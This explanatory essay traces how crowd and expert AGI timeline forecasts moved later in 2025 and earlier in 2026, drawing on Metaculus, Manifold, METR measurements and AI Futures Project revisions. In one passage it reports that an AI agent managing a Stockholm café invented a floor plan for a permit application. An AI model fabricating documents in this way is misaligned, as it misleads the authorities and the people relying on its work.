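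The approaching deadline explains little of this drop. If the yearly chance had stayed constant, a 47% chance before 2028 would have fallen to about 45% by April and 36% by December. The actual price was 25% in April and 15% around December. In November a moderator ruled that this market would resolve NO if another market did. That may have lowered the December price, but the largest drop came seven months before the rule.

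The individual prices are imprecise. In April they implied an 82% chance of AGI before 2041 but an 81% chance before 2042, although a later deadline cannot make an event less likely. They also implied a 25% chance that AGI would arrive in 2028, compared with 10% for 2027 and 8% for 2029.

The mean year shown on the Manifold market *AGI When?* also moved later. In early 2025 a trader asked why it had moved from 2027 to 2029, and by early April it was 2031. Other traders were discussing whether the last option, 2049, also covered later years. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2049 raises the mean by 2.2 years, so a few bets on 2049 could cause much of a shift this size.

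Markets that pay real money also became more cautious. In February 2025, Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27%, and Kalshi put it at 24%. Late in 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported odds of 11% to 15% for an announcement in 2026. The earlier and later odds cover about the same length of time, so a shorter window cannot explain the drop. However, they measure the chance of an announcement, which OpenAI could make for marketing reasons. The same report had Manifold traders evenly split on whether AGI would arrive before 2036, while the April series had reached 50% for arrival before 2029. Manifold has several AGI markets with different rules, so the gap between those two figures may not mean that traders pushed their forecasts back seven years.

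### Who was forecasting

New participants could have caused much of the move on Metaculus. The strong AGI question had 1,437 forecasters around the end of 2024 and about 1,800 at the end of October 2025. The site's recency formula gives the newest 350 of 1,800 forecasts about 99% of the weight. Those 350 include revisions by existing users as well as first forecasts by new ones, but forecasts last updated a year earlier had almost no effect on the October 2025 median.

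The number of forecasters on the weak AGI question grew from 747 in spring 2023 to 1,554 around the end of 2024. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI. If later arrivals were less enthusiastic than the first ones, the forecast date would move later even if no one changed their mind. As in 2022, no published figures show how large this effect was.

### Tests that chatbots are not built to pass

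Some of the weak AGI criteria became harder to settle as language models improved. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal, so forecasters have to guess what kind of Turing test would count. In a study that a Manifold trader cited in spring 2025, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes. A judge who knows chatbots can also expose most of them by asking for something they refuse to provide, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. A model would probably have to be built to pretend to be human to pass a serious test, and few developers have a commercial reason to build one.

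*Montezuma's Revenge* presents a similar problem, because developers sell chatbots and coding agents, which don't need to play Atari games. Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in about March 2025. One trader bet on "no" because of this game and the requirement for a unified system.

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared a list by Stefan Schubert on which the Atari game was the only weak AGI test still to be passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). Mollick added that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The list is too generous, because it counts the Winograd test as passed by GPT-3, when even GPT-4 narrowly missed it in OpenAI's own results, and because it does not address the limit on SAT exams in the training data.

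These obstacles are a good explanation for why the weak AGI date has steadily moved later. If the remaining tests depend on someone choosing to run them, better models won't necessarily bring the date closer, and forecasters can keep expecting a result about two years away.

Many forecasters may not have considered the questions' criteria. In July 2025, the weak AGI forecast still gave a 25% chance of success by 28 December. That is high, because a system would have had to meet the Atari and Turing test requirements within six months, and developers had shown little interest in meeting them. On the strong AGI question, *Forecasting AGI* judged that robotics was probably the limiting requirement. Forecasters who agreed should have changed their dates only a little in response to news about models solving mathematics and programming problems, but the median moved by years.

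80,000 Hours argues that the strong AGI question is both too strict and too lenient. A system that could do most remote jobs would fail if it couldn't assemble a model car, while a system that passed every test might still be unable to manage long projects or produce new scientific ideas. The question had the same flaws in 2023, so they do not explain why the forecast date moved in 2025.

### Rob Wiblin's account of 2025

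Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributes the change mainly to news about reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models made AGI seem close in early 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something similar to AGI within two or three years.

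Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Many people in the industry hoped that skills learned this way in mathematics and programming would carry over to messier work. According to Wiblin, the skills mostly did not carry over. The models became much better at mathematics and code but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. An employee of one AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline, because it removed one plausible route to very rapid progress.

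The gains were also expensive. Wiblin, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting models think for longer. Increasing thinking time from almost none to a minute is feasible, but there are not enough chips to give every user a hundred minutes. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer.

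The alternative, more training with reinforcement learning, also took a lot of computing power. A model may write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps helped. In pretraining, it learns something from every word it tries to predict. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

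Older doubts also received more attention. AI impressed people in demonstrations more than it changed their workplaces, and unlike new employees, models did not improve over their first months in a job. Even free and unlimited programming might speed up AI research only modestly, because research also requires experiments and ideas, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Wiblin was not confident in this explanation. AI companies had run into diminishing returns before, and each time they had found something else to scale up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before, and GPT-5, which many commentators called a failure, was on that faster trend.

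A February 2026 update from 80,000 Hours (2026) weakened the technical argument further. Epoch AI had pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so a price that looks prohibitive at launch soon becomes manageable. Ord's one-millionth estimate relied on limited data from early models. Several researchers also objected that reinforcement learning had made new tasks possible, noting that older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think.

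The timing is a bigger problem for the account. Wiblin places the swing towards longer timelines in the second half of 2025, but Manifold's prices had fallen by April, and the strong AGI median had already reached 2033 in July. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. Disappointment with reasoning models may have begun earlier than Wiblin suggests, but GPT-5 cannot have caused most of the change in the crowd forecasts.

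### Forecasters who revised their own dates

Comparing an individual's published forecasts over time avoids the problem of changing participants. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained his revised forecast after GPT-5's release in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He lowered his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

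Greenblatt relied largely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model has a "time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt had thought progress might be even faster, with time horizons reaching eight hours by August. He also suspected that o3 had caused a one-off jump.

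Greenblatt expected the length of tasks that models could complete to double about every 170 days in the years ahead. At that rate, models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. To reach that level by the start of 2028, task length would have to double every 96 days, and he expected AI to need more than a year beyond that level to fully automate research engineering. One reader objected that he gave too much weight to GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. The objection is fair for GPT-5, but Greenblatt based his argument on the trend over the whole year.

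Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, lengthened their timelines further. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

| Forecaster | Turn of 2024–25 | April 2025 | July or August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
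|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | end of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2032 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo first changed his forecast in February 2025. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work, and thought that slowing gains from pretraining had probably made him receptive to it. In November he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after correcting errors in the team's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, then to 2035 after early results from a new model. Wiblin reports that the team initially left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that including it added one to two years.

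Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, and stayed there through GPT-4's release until early 2025. By January 2026 it was later than 2029. Lifland's median fell from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. He named GPT-4 as a probable reason, although he could not remember exactly. His median later fell to 2031, about 19 years earlier than in July 2022, and then rose by three to four years.

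Several newspapers made the revisions look larger than they were by comparing 2027, originally the team's most likely year, with the later medians. When a forecast allows for long delays, its most likely year usually comes before its median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, and by January 2026 he had pushed it back by about two and a half years.

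## 2026: forecasts shorten again, and earlier ones are scored

In July 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of 8 November 2030 for strong AGI, about 11 months earlier than the October 2031 median that The Decoder reported in spring 2023, just after GPT-4's release. The new median was also three years earlier than that of January 2026, so the shift toward later dates in 2025 had more than reversed. The weak AGI median also moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, but it was still about 20 months later than in spring 2023.

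| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Weak AGI interquartile range | Strong AGI median | Strong AGI interquartile range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | October 2031 | – | The Decoder |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
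| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

Metaculus does not date these listings. Copies from 26 July and 26 October 2026 have identical figures, and by October the 25% date for weak AGI had passed, so the last row probably dates from July. The June figures could also be older than their copy, which was made on 20 June. If they do date from 20 June, the strong AGI median moved more than two years in about five weeks.

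The late end of the range moved most between the two readings. The 75% date for strong AGI moved almost five years earlier, while the 25% date moved only one year earlier. The median was now 4.3 years away, half as far as in spring 2023. A median that close corresponds to a constant yearly chance of about 15% that strong AGI arrives, up from 7.8% in 2023.

The crowd's forecasts also became more consistent with each other. In March 2023, they implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before strong AGI, which is the wrong order. In July 2026, the crowd expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI, or around January 2030. That was still before its date for strong AGI, but by only ten months.

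General models are improving at games even without special training, which may explain part of the change in the weak AGI date. In May, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time, after about 112,000 steps. A model that needs that many steps might still exceed the weak AGI question's limit on playing time.

### What changed forecasters' minds

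In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) traces the return to shorter forecasts to December 2025, when tens of thousands of programmers tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

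As far as Wiblin could tell, no one had solved the problems sceptics had pointed to, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. His explanation is that more computing power and more reinforcement learning made mistakes rarer at each step of a task. These gains compound over a long task, so steady progress can look like the sudden arrival of agents that work. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

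METR also measured rapid progress, with time horizons still doubling about every four months, as they had in 2025. By July 2026, the best models often finished tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure them properly.

Wiblin gives several reasons not to read too much into this. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, and programming is only part of AI research. METR's rule of thumb is that, at the task length where models succeed half the time, they always complete a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the middle group. The people METR timed were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. That would make the measured task lengths ten times shorter, although models would make up the difference in about 13 months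 at one doubling every four months.

Performance also depends on how easily someone can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on such tasks than on METR's; its author had expected a factor of four. It also estimates that they are two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's, so the same models can have time horizons that differ by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the type of task. The author concluded that progress in 2026 would be faster than expected.

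AI's poor performance on messy work was the only development that pushed Wiblin towards a later date. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés with human managers fail too, so this is weak evidence on its own. On AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

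Revenue gave a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May, after growing for five and a half months at a pace that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. Wiblin calculates that at this pace it would equal the world economy in early 2028, so the growth cannot last. The sales show that businesses find the models useful, and gross margins above 70% suggest that Anthropic is not selling at a loss to win customers. But a company can earn this much from models that do parts of many jobs without being able to do any entire job.

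Wiblin also withdrew much of his January argument that progress was becoming too expensive. Redwood Research found that models had continued to cost about 3% as much as a person doing the same task, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them more to do.

Anthropic's reports about its own research were harder to interpret. The company said Claude wrote 80% of the code it adopted and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In one experiment, judged by AI models, its Mythos model suggested a better research direction than the human researcher in 64% of cases, but Anthropic had selected cases in which the researcher had gone wrong. Where researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was 20%. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, Mythos also brought roughly six months of progress in three months,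 before the earlier pace returned. Wiblin thinks the model's unusual size explains that jump.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It tried one approach after another before succeeding with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin did not change his dates, because he already expected AI to excel at mathematics, where computers can check answers. He recorded this view on 3 July, before the much larger results of the autumn.

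Altogether, Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year, which he considered typical of people who follow the field closely. The strong AGI median moved by three years between January and July. None of the evidence Wiblin lists concerns robots, so forecasters may again have paid little attention to the strong AGI question's robotics test. Some, however, may expect automated AI research to solve robotics quickly.

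### Forecasts by the same people

The strong AGI question had about 1,900 forecasters in both June and July, so at most about 100 can have joined between the readings. Newcomers could still have moved the median considerably, because the newest 100 of 1,900 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight under Metaculus' recency formula.

Following the same people over time removes this problem. Suppose three forecasters give dates of 2030, 2035 and 2045, and two newcomers then give 2028 and 2029. The overall median falls from 2035 to 2030 although no one has changed their mind, while the median for the original three stays at 2035.

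FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 13 people's forecasts from 2023 to April 2026, alongside those of Metaculus and FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasting tools. It includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise dates with some measure of uncertainty. The dates had to be for roughly the same milestone, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

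Most of these forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, although Tamay Besiroglu did not. During 2025, several moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 expected AGI sooner than before.

The chart is better evidence of the direction of these changes than of their size. Definitions differ between forecasters and sometimes between one person's own forecasts, so a forecast can appear to change when only the definition has. FutureSearch grouped the forecasts under four dates, placing some from January 2026 under late 2025, and had to estimate some uncertainty ranges. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic appear separately but have worked on forecasts together, so their revisions are not independent. People who see no reason to change their forecast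 may not publish a new one, which makes the agreement in early 2026 less impressive.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from Kokotajlo and Lifland's team, the AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

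By August the three forecasters' medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain a simple version of the calculation in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They call the factor by which AI speeds up programmers the "uplift" and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

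The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same rate of growth would lead to an automated coder in about 44 months, in spring 2030.

The team's dates also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters had not applied this assumption consistently before, so earlier and later medians are not strictly comparable.

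Three months later the team made a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, in his August forecast, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

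All members of the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo's median for that second milestone was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

This revision is based mainly on one assessment of one company. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasters wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, but they use related data and could all be wrong for the same reason.

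In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid internal progress, so a report confirming it should not have been a great surprise.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had helped spread doubts about AI agents in 2025, also shortened his forecast in November. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he forecast that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason.

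### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Other informed forecasters still gave dates decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Without that assumption, the medians would be later.

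This definition is strict because a single difficult occupation could delay the date for years. The panel also answered before METR's November report and the autumn's results in mathematics. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given 2060 for "advanced AI", which was arguably an easier milestone, so their timelines had probably shortened too. The size of that shift can't be measured directly because both the question and the participants changed.

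Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November. But Erdil put the chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

Much of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's comes from disagreement about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. If the systems that replace researchers still need scarce chips for every experiment, progress might only double in speed. Wiblin considers this possible, but thinks progress could also become 10 or 20 times faster. It is also unclear whether training on programming and other checkable tasks will make models good at running a business. For these reasons, forecasters who agree about today's models can reasonably give dates ten years or more apart.

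### Scores for earlier forecasts

Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Developments that the leaders expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

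Todd counts his own March 2025 forecast among those that were too slow. He had correctly expected the main methods of improving AI to keep working, but he underestimated what models would be able to do by the end of 2026.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They raised this to about 75% once they had data up to July 2026. The result depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, although they considered that method less reliable.

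These results give superforecasters good reason to expect faster progress over the next year or two. They are much weaker evidence about AGI dates, because no one knows what level of performance on today's measures would amount to AGI. In Kokotajlo's simple model, for example, raising the uplift required for an automated coder from 20 to 200 moves the date from May 2028 to October 2029. The predictions for 2026 are the same with either threshold, so scoring them cannot show which threshold is right.

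Eighteen months is also a short test, and many of its questions depend on the same events, so several wrong answers could reflect one missed development. For example, someone who failed to foresee useful coding agents would probably also have underestimated revenue, task lengths and the use of AI in research.
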